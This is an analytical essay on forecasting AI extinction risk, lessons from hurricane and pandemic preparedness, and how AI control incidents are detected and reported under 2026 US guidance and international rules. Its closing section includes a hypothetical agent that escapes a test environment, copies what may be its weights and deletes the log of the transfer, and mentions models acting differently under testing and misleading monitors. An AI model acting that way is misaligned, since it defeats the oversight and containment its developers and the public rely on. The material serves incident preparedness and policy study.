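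Like Knight's manufacturer, someone estimating the risk of extinction from AI has no record of similar cases (a "reference class"). People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can help forecast catastrophes that have never been observed. No one has recorded an asteroid wiping out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. They can then use physics to calculate how large an impact would have to be to destroy agriculture worldwide. AI has no equivalent theory, and small AI incidents are little help in forecasting a catastrophe. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal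 points out that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current AI rather than the future systems people are worried about.

Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster has to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor note that judgements differed widely in FRI's tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. In their written explanations, participants speculated about how AI might behave and offered hardly any quantitative models.

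Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record, which people often treat as a reason to trust their judgement, is almost no evidence of skill with very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast. The first always reports it, while the second never goes below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first scores better under the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take around a trillion.

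These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough, because about five of the events would happen and the cautious forecaster would have predicted ten. So it is possible to test skill at forecasting rare events in general. But nobody can assemble 1,000 separate questions about AI catastrophes and wait for the answers, so the objection still applies to the forecasts in dispute.

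Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also pushes estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a probability of zero to something that then happens. A forecaster who is unsure whether a risk is 1% or one in a million may prefer to report the higher figure.

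### Replies from forecasters

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that people who avoid numbers still make predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, favour policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Hickman asks how small "negligible" is, and by how much the risk would increase.

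She also thinks numbers make it easier to see why people disagree. In her example, a sceptic puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and a pessimist puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate to one in a thousand. The pessimist, who had expected the attack, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

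The sceptic's numbers contradict each other. If the attack has a 1% chance of happening, and existential catastrophe would then have a one in a thousand chance, that path alone contributes one in 100,000 (0.01 × 0.001), which is ten times the sceptic's original total. This helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had just said "very unlikely" each time. But consistent beliefs are not necessarily accurate, and the sceptic and the pessimist could each be consistent and still differ by a factor of 10,000.

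Hickman's real-world example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% two weeks before it happened, while commentators were still publishing confident predictions both ways. This shows that a crowd can use new evidence well when there is plenty of it. But wars have many precedents, and troops were visibly gathering at the border.

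Hickman also suggests giving less weight to people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress. That seems sensible, but the tournament's results so far give little support for judging views on extinction this way, because forecasters' accuracy was unrelated to their beliefs about risk.

Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, replied that even if the numbers are useless, uncertainty "cuts both ways", because if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom, so they leave aside the possibility that the estimates are too low. Someone else might instead require developers to justify exposing the public to a possible catastrophe. Better forecasts would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about who should bear the burden of proof.

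### Forecasts that people can test

Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, and Narayanan co-wrote Murphy and colleagues' paper on FRI's panel. Forecasts of such milestones have been fairly accurate over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions of 421 people with what happened by the end of 2025. Most of these people were early in their careers and expected fast progress.

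| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% after a new model | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% after a new model | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

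The forecasters were close on AI progress in mathematics and software but greatly underestimated it in hacking. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Two misses are too few to establish a pattern, but these are among the forecasts that an agency planning for AI-assisted attacks would most need to get right.

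AI progress can also nearly reach a year-end forecast while the survey is still open. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measuring length by how long a human expert would take. The record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

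Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose even faster. The index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two strong earlier models. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* is a small play-money market on the best result by the end of 2026. At some point before Anthropic's announcement, the traders' median was about 30%, and they gave a one in three chance to a score of 40% or more. They expected a large rise but still underestimated it, though the result was well within their range.

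Forecasters can also use trends to predict some kinds of misuse. The FBI's figure for cybercrime losses doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% growth a year. FRI's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If losses kept growing at the earlier rate, they would reach about $87 billion. Three years is a short trend, but trend lines did better than individual forecasters in the tournament, so a finance ministry might want to plan for larger losses than the experts expect.

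Even a concrete question can have an unclear answer. FRI's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

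AI systems may soon do much of this forecasting. FRI reported in July 2026 that several models had matched superforecasters on its test, ForecastBench. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from 2024. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the market prices they started from. Stronger models could improve forecasts of milestones, but they would have no more past AI catastrophes to learn from than people do.

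### What Britain's risk assessment leaves out

Officials need such forecasts to apply the two limits in Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, which are a horizon of two years and an annual probability of 1 in 100,000. Mengesha and colleagues add that the assessment treats AI as a long-term influence on other risks rather than as a possible emergency in its own right.

The likelihood rule would probably not exclude an AI catastrophe. The superforecasters, the more sceptical group in the 2022 tournament, gave a median of 0.38% by 2100. That averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the rule's minimum. The FRI panel's estimate of 0.08% by 2030, which assumes slow progress, is about 1 in 6,000 a year. An official who agreed with the tournament's lowest estimates could still exclude AI, and nobody could use a record of past forecasts to show that the official was wrong.

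The two-year limit would also exclude any catastrophe that requires AI able to outperform skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, if the assessor accepted the dates given by FRI's median expert. That expert thinks that such AI, if it arrives this century, will most likely do so around 2050, and gives only a one in four chance that it will come by 2039. Yet the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold in 13 months, so a danger that seems distant could arrive within two years.

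Britain partly makes up for this with a separate National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 tested all 23 of the government's response capabilities. But some of what a government needs in an AI emergency may take years to create. If a new legal power to shut down computing takes three years to draft, pass and rehearse, a government that looks only two years ahead will start too late, even if its forecasts are perfect.

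## How preparedness performed in hurricanes and pandemics

A government can foresee a disaster correctly and still be unprepared for it. American officials had studied the possible flooding of New Orleans for years before Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005. A pandemic had topped Britain's risk registers for a decade before COVID-19. Both governments had also held large exercises. Critics of preparedness often cite these two failures, while supporters point to countries where preparedness seems to have saved many lives.

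### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, so the levees trap water inside once the city floods. In 1998 Hurricane Georges turned away at the last moment, and Louisiana's emergency planners began to study what would have happened if it had not. In August 2000 they asked FEMA for money to write a plan. FEMA paid for some background studies but did not fund the plan until 2004. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Katrina, attributes the delay partly to budget problems, disputes over the scope of the work and the transfer of FEMA staff to homeland security.

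In July 2004, more than 300 officials spent about a week working through an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, floods covered New Orleans and 67,000 people died. Another 200,000 to 300,000 needed evacuating after the storm, and hospital generators failed before rescuers could move the patients. The planners had so little time that they used the exercise to draft a plan, instead of testing one already written, as is usual.

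FEMA had thought the original proposal too expensive, so Louisiana officials cut six of its 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm, which officials later said other plans already covered. Officials put off a follow-up session in September 2004 because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel, and held it only in late July 2005. By then, participants judged that they had done less than 10% of the transport planning. Their draft called for 600 buses, ready 50 hours before a storm arrived, but no level of government arranged them. Moving 200,000 people at 50 per bus would have taken about seven trips by each bus, and a FEMA official thought the job would take 5,000 buses a day.

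Katrina arrived a month later. It killed more than 1,500 people and left tens of thousands without essentials for almost a week, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs reported in *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). Pam's projected death toll was about forty times too high, partly because most residents left the city before the storm. But the exercise had correctly identified much of what would go wrong afterwards.

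Even the unfinished plan helped, and the steps that planners had worked out in detail went fairly well. Under the plan, rescue crews would take people to the nearest dry ground, and other teams would drive them from there to medical sites for assessment. The crews rescued thousands of people, some of whom reached two of the three sites the planners had envisaged. But the planners had not finished working out the transport from dry ground, and other people waited there for days without food or water because nobody came to drive them out.

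Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reported that state and local officials later argued that ideas from the exercise had reduced the damage. They had an interest in saying so, but the difference between the rescues and the missing buses supports their claim. The exercise was less useful for problems that nobody had solved. Participants foresaw that floodwater would trap hospital patients, but still had no way to evacuate them when Katrina hit.

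### Britain's plan for influenza

The UK COVID-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry with legal power to compel evidence, first examined how prepared the country had been. Its chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*).

The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. It treated widespread infection as inevitable, so it concentrated on caring for the sick and managing the dead. Officials believed that a country ready for influenza would be ready for other respiratory diseases too. They never updated the strategy, and ministers largely abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived.

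Britain had a separate programme for rarer and deadlier infections such as Ebola, and that programme did use contact tracing and isolation. During the West African Ebola epidemic, Britain had three cases and no onward spread. But the programme was for small outbreaks, and its four new centres for airborne diseases had eight beds in total. COVID-19 required this programme's methods on the scale of the influenza plan, and nobody had planned for that combination.

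Officials had come close to discovering this gap in February 2016, in an exercise called Alice. They discussed an imaginary outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, with 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. They drew up 12 actions, including a briefing on how South Korea had handled MERS and a comparison of the costs of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone and completed neither the briefing nor the comparison.

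Exercise Cygnus followed in October 2016. More than 950 people from across government, the health service and prisons spent three days responding to a simulated influenza pandemic that would kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons. In June 2020, work on 14 of them was still incomplete.

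Ministers had set up a board in 2017 to carry out the work, but it did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Many of its staff had been diverted to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Hallett found that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. Long before Cygnus, a 2003 exercise held after the first British case of the coronavirus disease SARS had produced some of the same lessons, with warnings about contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes.

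Completing all 22 lessons would still have left a large gap in Britain's preparations. Cygnus began in the seventh week of its imaginary pandemic, so the participants could not practise stopping the virus early. Better plans for crowded hospitals and care homes would have helped in 2020, but they would not have given Britain a mass testing system, which it had to build from scratch during the pandemic.

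Hallett believes that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if officials had acted on past exercises. An inquiry can establish which tasks they left undone, but it is much harder to say how many of the country's more than 225,000 COVID-19 deaths those tasks would have prevented.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea had a serious MERS outbreak in 2015, after a traveller brought the virus home and it spread through hospitals. The authorities quarantined about 17,000 people. Afterwards, the country added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. When COVID-19 reached South Korea in January 2020, officials could find and isolate infectious people early. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, also expanded testing fast, quarantined people who might have been exposed and restricted international travel.

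By contrast, Public Health England regarded a few hundred cases of a dangerous new infection as "large scale". Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the inquiry that the agency had refused to use private laboratories. In September 2020 his department acknowledged that studying Asian countries sooner might have helped it start building testing systems earlier.

These comparisons suggest that capacity built after one epidemic can help in the next, even when the virus is new, but they cannot show how much of the success was due to preparation. Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed, so both could control who entered more easily than most countries. Their recent experience of epidemics may also have made people more willing to cooperate.

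### Cyclones in Bangladesh

In November 1970 a cyclone killed between 300,000 and 500,000 people in what was then East Pakistan. After independence, the new government of Bangladesh and the Red Crescent founded the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, whose volunteers carry warnings to coastal villages. Over the following decades the country also built concrete shelters and embankments.

| Cyclone | Deaths in Bangladesh |
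|---|---|
| 1970 (Bhola) | 300,000 to 500,000 |
| 1991 | About 138,000 |
| 2007 (Sidr) | About 4,200 |
| 2020 (Amphan) | Fewer than 50 |

Haque and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, credited the decline to warnings, shelters, evacuation plans, embankments, tree planting and greater public awareness. The death tolls alone do not prove this, because the storms differed. Sidr, for example, came ashore near a large mangrove forest that absorbed some of its force. Bangladesh also became richer, so more people had solid houses and ways to hear a warning.

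Bern and colleagues (1993) give better evidence in *Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991*, because they compared people who had been through the same storm. Their survey collected information on 1,123 people. Everyone who took refuge in a concrete or brick building survived, while nearly 22% of those who did not reach one died. The sample was not random, and people near solid buildings may have been safer for other reasons. Still, the difference is so large that the buildings almost certainly saved lives. The finding also helps to explain why so many people died in 1991 even though the warning programme was nearly twenty years old, since a warning is of limited use to people with nowhere safe to go.

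### Did better-prepared countries have fewer deaths?

COVID-19 also let researchers compare many countries at once. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, ranked the United States first among 195 countries. It scores each country from 0 to 100 on its ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The score also covers the country's health system, its compliance with international norms and its "risk environment", which includes how effective its government is and how unequal its society is.

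*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores on the index with reported COVID-19 deaths up to July 2020 and found a weak correlation in the wrong direction (r = 0.31), with more deaths in countries that scored higher. The relationship later reversed among major European Union countries and Britain. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of 0.52 there early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020 and −0.55 by July 2021.

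Reported deaths are a poor basis for comparing countries. A country with good laboratories records more of its COVID-19 deaths, and richer countries tend to have older populations, who are more likely to die of the disease. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports that, 300 days after a country's first case, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with a 3% higher reported death rate. After correcting for unrecorded deaths, the associated death rate was 7% lower. Correcting for age as well made it 10% lower, though that result was on the edge of statistical significance.

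Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, applied similar corrections to 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, whatever the recorded cause. For each country, they calculated

comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ expected COVID-19 deaths,

where the expected deaths are those the country would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at the American rate for their age. The average ratio was 1.79. After allowing for national income, a score five points higher went with a ratio 0.21 lower. Ledesma and colleagues concluded that preparing for pandemics reduces deaths.

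That conclusion depends heavily on one set of estimates. Many countries have incomplete death records, so researchers use statistical models to estimate their excess deaths. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they substituted estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. They note that the WHO and *Economist* models rely more on reported deaths. Some of the study's researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index.

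Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided much of this problem by using only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies scored about ten points higher on average and had fewer excess deaths, so much of the overall pattern may reflect differences between rich and poor countries. A real effect would also be harder to detect in the two smaller groups.

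According to PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, higher scores on the index strongly predicted lower excess mortality in places that are not islands, but had no meaningful relationship with it on islands. Many islands could keep the virus out by closing their borders, an ability the index did not measure well.

The parts of the index are more informative than the total. In Jang and colleagues' analysis for 2021, only early detection and the risk environment were significantly related to deaths. When Ledesma and colleagues changed the source of their death estimates, the risk environment was also the only category that still predicted lower mortality. Even in their main analysis, a country's score for exercising its response plans was not significantly related to mortality. The United States ranked first overall on the index but 41st among 57 high-income countries on the mortality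 ratio.

A government could reasonably invest in early detection on this evidence. The evidence that raising the overall score would save lives is much weaker, because the index partly measures how rich and well governed a country already is.

### Do exercises improve real responses?

Researchers have little direct evidence that exercises lead to better responses. In a systematic review of training for hospital staff, Hsu and colleagues (2004) found 21 studies, most with serious design weaknesses. Seventeen examined disaster drills, and none examined tabletop exercises. The drill studies suggested that drills helped staff learn procedures and find problems.

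Later research has not filled the gap. Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014), in *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, wrote that agencies evaluated exercises inconsistently and that little research explained what could be concluded from the results. Large emergencies are rare, so there are few chances to check such conclusions against a real response. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* cites studies in which exercises improved health workers' teamwork, knowledge and confidence. These gains may plausibly improve the response to an emergency, but staff would still fail if they had no ambulances.

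Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed and interviewed healthcare staff who had responded to a mass-casualty terrorist incident. They noted that there was limited evidence of how exercises affect real incidents. This kind of study can show whether staff found earlier exercises useful, but not how many patients would have died without them. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, reviewed research from 2013 to 2024 to find ways to improve exercises, rather than to determine whether they work.

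A health ministry could run a better test by choosing at random which hospitals hold an exercise this year and which wait until next year. It could then give all of them an unannounced drill and measure how quickly they respond. This would be stronger evidence than asking participants whether they feel prepared, though it would not show how the hospitals would perform in a catastrophe.

Exercises have been better at revealing weaknesses than at getting them fixed. Pam revealed the shortage of transport, and Cygnus revealed the lack of spare capacity in hospitals and social care. Such weaknesses remain if the agency that holds the exercise doesn't act on the findings.

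### Three criticisms

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called some plans "fantasy documents". He argued that an organisation responsible for something nobody knows how to control, such as an enormous oil spill or recovery from a nuclear war, may write a plan to convince the public that experts can handle it. The organisation makes the plan believable by comparing the disaster with something familiar. Such a plan can reassure people even if nobody could carry it out.

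Britain's belief that an influenza plan would work for other diseases fits this description fairly well. The Pam and Cygnus exercises fit it less well, because their organisers reported alarming results. But few people heard the results of Cygnus. The association of English local councils obtained the report only after another organisation took legal action in 2020. So officials could know that the plans were inadequate while people outside government still thought Britain was among the best-prepared countries in the world.

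*The myth of preparedness*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, criticises Project Argus, a series of British counter-terrorism exercises. People such as shop and hotel managers watch a film of a bomb exploding and decide what to do next on a fixed timetable, with five minutes to communicate with people nearby and 15 minutes to take control. The essay argues that such exercises resemble a ritual, because organisers claim to prepare people for the unexpected but present the next attack as inevitable and leave out its causes. As a result, it argues, participants learn to restore normal business instead of asking what should change.

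The essay interprets the exercises but gives no evidence about whether managers who attended would respond better. A hotel manager can do little about the causes of terrorism but may still save guests by knowing where to send them. The criticism is more serious for a national government, which can act on causes. Cygnus's organisers started the exercise in the seventh week of an imagined pandemic, so they assumed that the virus had already escaped control, much as the Argus films start with the explosion.

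In his SSRC essay on Katrina, Lakoff objects to the question "are we prepared?" because it directs attention to evacuation plans, hospital capacity and the electricity grid, and away from poverty and the number of people without health insurance. The planners of the Hurricane Pam exercise knew that about 100,000 people around New Orleans had no transport, but they treated this as a shortage of buses. Someone focused on poverty might have asked why so many people could not afford to leave.

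The pandemic supports Lakoff's point. Hallett found that high rates of heart disease, diabetes and obesity had made Britain more vulnerable, and that its health and care services ran close to or beyond capacity in normal times. For the inquiry, two experts on health inequality examined 12 of the country's exercises and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people. Mortality was also strongly related to the "risk environment", which suggests that a society's ordinary condition matters at least as much as its emergency plans.

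This argument supports broadening the definition of preparedness more than abandoning it. Even a government determined to end poverty would need evacuation buses during the decades that might take. But officials who count only emergency equipment as preparedness could miss cheaper or more effective ways to reduce the damage.

### Failed execution or a failed approach?

Defenders of preparedness can reply that Katrina and COVID-19 were failures of execution, in which officials found the problems but did not fix them. On this view, the disasters show what happens when a government does not prepare. Lakoff noticed in 2005 that people who think in terms of preparedness would interpret Katrina this way and respond with more of the same kind of preparation. The reply can become impossible to disprove if its supporters credit every success to preparation and blame every failure on a lack of it.

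One way to test preparedness is to compare the completed and uncompleted parts of the same plan. If the completed parts worked, the approach was probably sound. Hurricane Katrina gives some support for the approach, since the rescue method worked where it was used and the failure was in transport, which was missing. Similarly, in the 1991 survey in Bangladesh, people who could reach solid buildings survived the storm that killed many of their neighbours.

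If a government carried out its plan and still failed, that would suggest the plan itself was flawed. Britain's 2011 strategy probably had such a flaw. Planners did not aim to stop a new virus, so even perfect execution would have left the country without mass testing or quarantine. They might have avoided this bad choice of what to prepare for if they had considered a wider range of diseases.

Officials should also ask how often governments finish such work. If most lose interest within a few years, officials should expect poor execution and lower their estimate of r, the share of damage that a programme would avert. Suppose a programme would avert 30% of the damage if completed in full. If officials complete only 8 of 22 tasks, as Britain had after Cygnus, and the benefit falls in proportion, r drops to about 11%. For a programme that costs $200 million a year against a possible $1 trillion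 loss, the break-even probability rises from 0.07% to 0.18% a year. The benefit could fall further if the tasks depend on one another, as rescue boats and buses did in New Orleans.

Nobody has a reliable completion rate for this calculation. Researchers could produce one by tracking, over several years, whether the recommendations from a large sample of exercises were carried out, including exercises that were not followed by a famous disaster. Inquiries mostly examine failures, so they may make neglect look more common than it is.

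### Conditions for success

Recent suffering seems to be a powerful motive to prepare. Bangladesh, South Korea and Taiwan all built capacity after disasters on their own territory. Near-misses and mild emergencies had less effect. Louisiana waited almost six years after Hurricane Georges to hold its exercise, and the mild influenza pandemic of 2009 gave British governments what Hallett called "a false sense of security".

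The successful countries also spent money on things that people could use immediately, such as shelters, laboratories and isolation beds. These had to work together and have enough capacity. Warnings save more lives when there are enough shelters, and a testing system that can handle only a few hundred patients is too small to control a pandemic.

Preparedness systems also work better when they are used often. Cyclones strike Bangladesh often enough for volunteers to practise in real storms and for officials to see what needs repair. A government preparing for an unprecedented catastrophe gets no such practice and has no recent disaster to keep ministers interested.

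Hallett's recommendations are partly meant to create that pressure by other means. She wants Britain to hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, publishing the findings within three months and an action plan within six. She also wants outside experts to challenge the government's assumptions. Deadlines alone may not be enough, since the board set up after Cygnus had one and was two years behind when COVID-19 arrived. Publication would at least let hospitals, local councils and voters see which tasks had not been done.

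## Detecting, reporting and escalating an AI incident

An AI incident may begin on one company's computers, where nobody outside can see it. By contrast, forecasters tracked Hurricane Katrina for days before it reached Louisiana, and anyone could see hospitals filling with COVID-19 patients. For most types of AI incident, only the developer can see the early signs, and developers have the least incentive to report them. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls this "detection asymmetry". A government can respond only if someone at the company notices the signs, understands them and tells an official who can act.

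Each of these steps has known weaknesses. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no agreement on the best warning signs of a loss of control. Detection depended on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with little outside checking. Models may also behave differently during testing.

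### From a monitor alert to a national decision

Suppose a company leaves an unreleased AI agent working on hacking exercises overnight. At 2:10 a.m. an automated monitor flags a connection from the test environment to an outside server. The engineer on call takes half an hour to establish that none of the exercises required the connection. She then stops the test and cuts the connection.

By 5:00 the security team knows that the agent got out through a misconfigured gateway, sent several large files to the server and deleted the log entry that recorded the transfer. The files may include the model's weights. The team cannot tell whether a copy of the model is now running elsewhere.

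At 7:00 the company's executives have to decide whether to pause similar tests and whom to call. The federal official who answers at 8:00 has to judge whether the incident is a national problem or only the company's. If it is national, security officials may spend the afternoon deciding whether to ask cloud companies in several countries to search for copies of the AI.

The warning could stop at any of these people. The engineer might dismiss the alert, or the security team might spend a week checking the facts before telling anyone. The official might not know which part of the government handles such warnings, the gap that worried Wasil and colleagues in 2024.

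### The October 2026 guidance

American agencies addressed the company's part of this chain in October 2026, after a summer in which several developers' models escaped from test environments. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The practices are voluntary. The agencies use "super intelligence", the government's current term, where most people would say advanced AI.

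Under one definition, a control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

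A computer system or its information is the target of an ordinary cyber incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. The two can overlap, as when an agent hacks another company, but an agent can also cause a control incident by making an unauthorised payment or moving machinery without permission.

The overnight escape would be a control incident. If a properly configured gateway had blocked the agent, it would probably have been a near-miss. If the agent had followed instructions that a hacker planted in a web page, the agencies would not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause. The engineer cannot know at 2:40 a.m. which of these happened, so she has to stop the agent before anyone classifies the event.

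When the NSA (2026) announced the guidance, it defined control incidents more narrowly, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that relied on the announcement might not count an escape that its staff stopped before it caused any harm.

The agencies group ten practices into five stages.

| Stage | Practice | What it could mean in the overnight escape |
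|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Give the agent only the access its exercises require |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel response readiness | Rehearse an escape and agree in advance how serious it would be |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Flag the connection at 2:10 |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Check that the agent cannot mislead or disable the monitor |
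| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Keep a log that the agent cannot delete, and work out what it sent |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Stop the agent and cut its connections |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Repair the gateway, and look for similar faults, before restarting the test |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Warn the owner of the outside server |
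| Report | 9. Notify government | Tell NIST, the NSA and CISA |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish an account that other developers can learn from |

NIST, NSA and CISA give their most concrete advice on preparation. They tell developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigured systems. Developers should let agents reach only an approved list of internet addresses where possible, use infrastructure that they discard after one test, and restrict any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights. They should also write a policy that matches responses to particular scenarios, and build systems that enforce it automatically. The agencies also recommend drills, a way for outsiders to report incidents to the company, and independent auditors.

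The monitor is a weak point in this scheme. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October 2026 that leading developers relied almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because people could not read all the data. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone. They also want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have explained the risks.

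A developer could follow all ten practices and still not know how serious its incident was. The agencies ask each company to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list a common scoring system among the areas for future work. Until they produce one, "significant" has no shared meaning, so one company could treat the overnight escape as an emergency and another could log it as a minor gateway fault.

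The division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users is also unsettled. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on these incidents in May 2026, but *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's November bulletin on the findings, still listed this division as future work.

### Who has to report, to whom and how fast

At the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguished information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments for learning and prevention, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. The October guidance invites companies to tell the agencies about near-misses as well as incidents. Binding reporting duties are narrower and vary considerably by jurisdiction.

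| Rule | Who reports | To whom | What triggers a report | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident", usually one that has already caused harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | An incident defined much as in California | 72 hours |
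| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Providers that have signed it | The same authorities | A serious incident, including a model copying its own weights out | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
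| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authorities | A serious incident | 15 days at most; 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure |
| China's 2025 emergency response guide | Providers of generative AI services | Chinese regulators | Ten categories of incident, graded at four levels of severity | At most 4 hours for most network operators, under separate cybersecurity rules that cover the more serious incidents |

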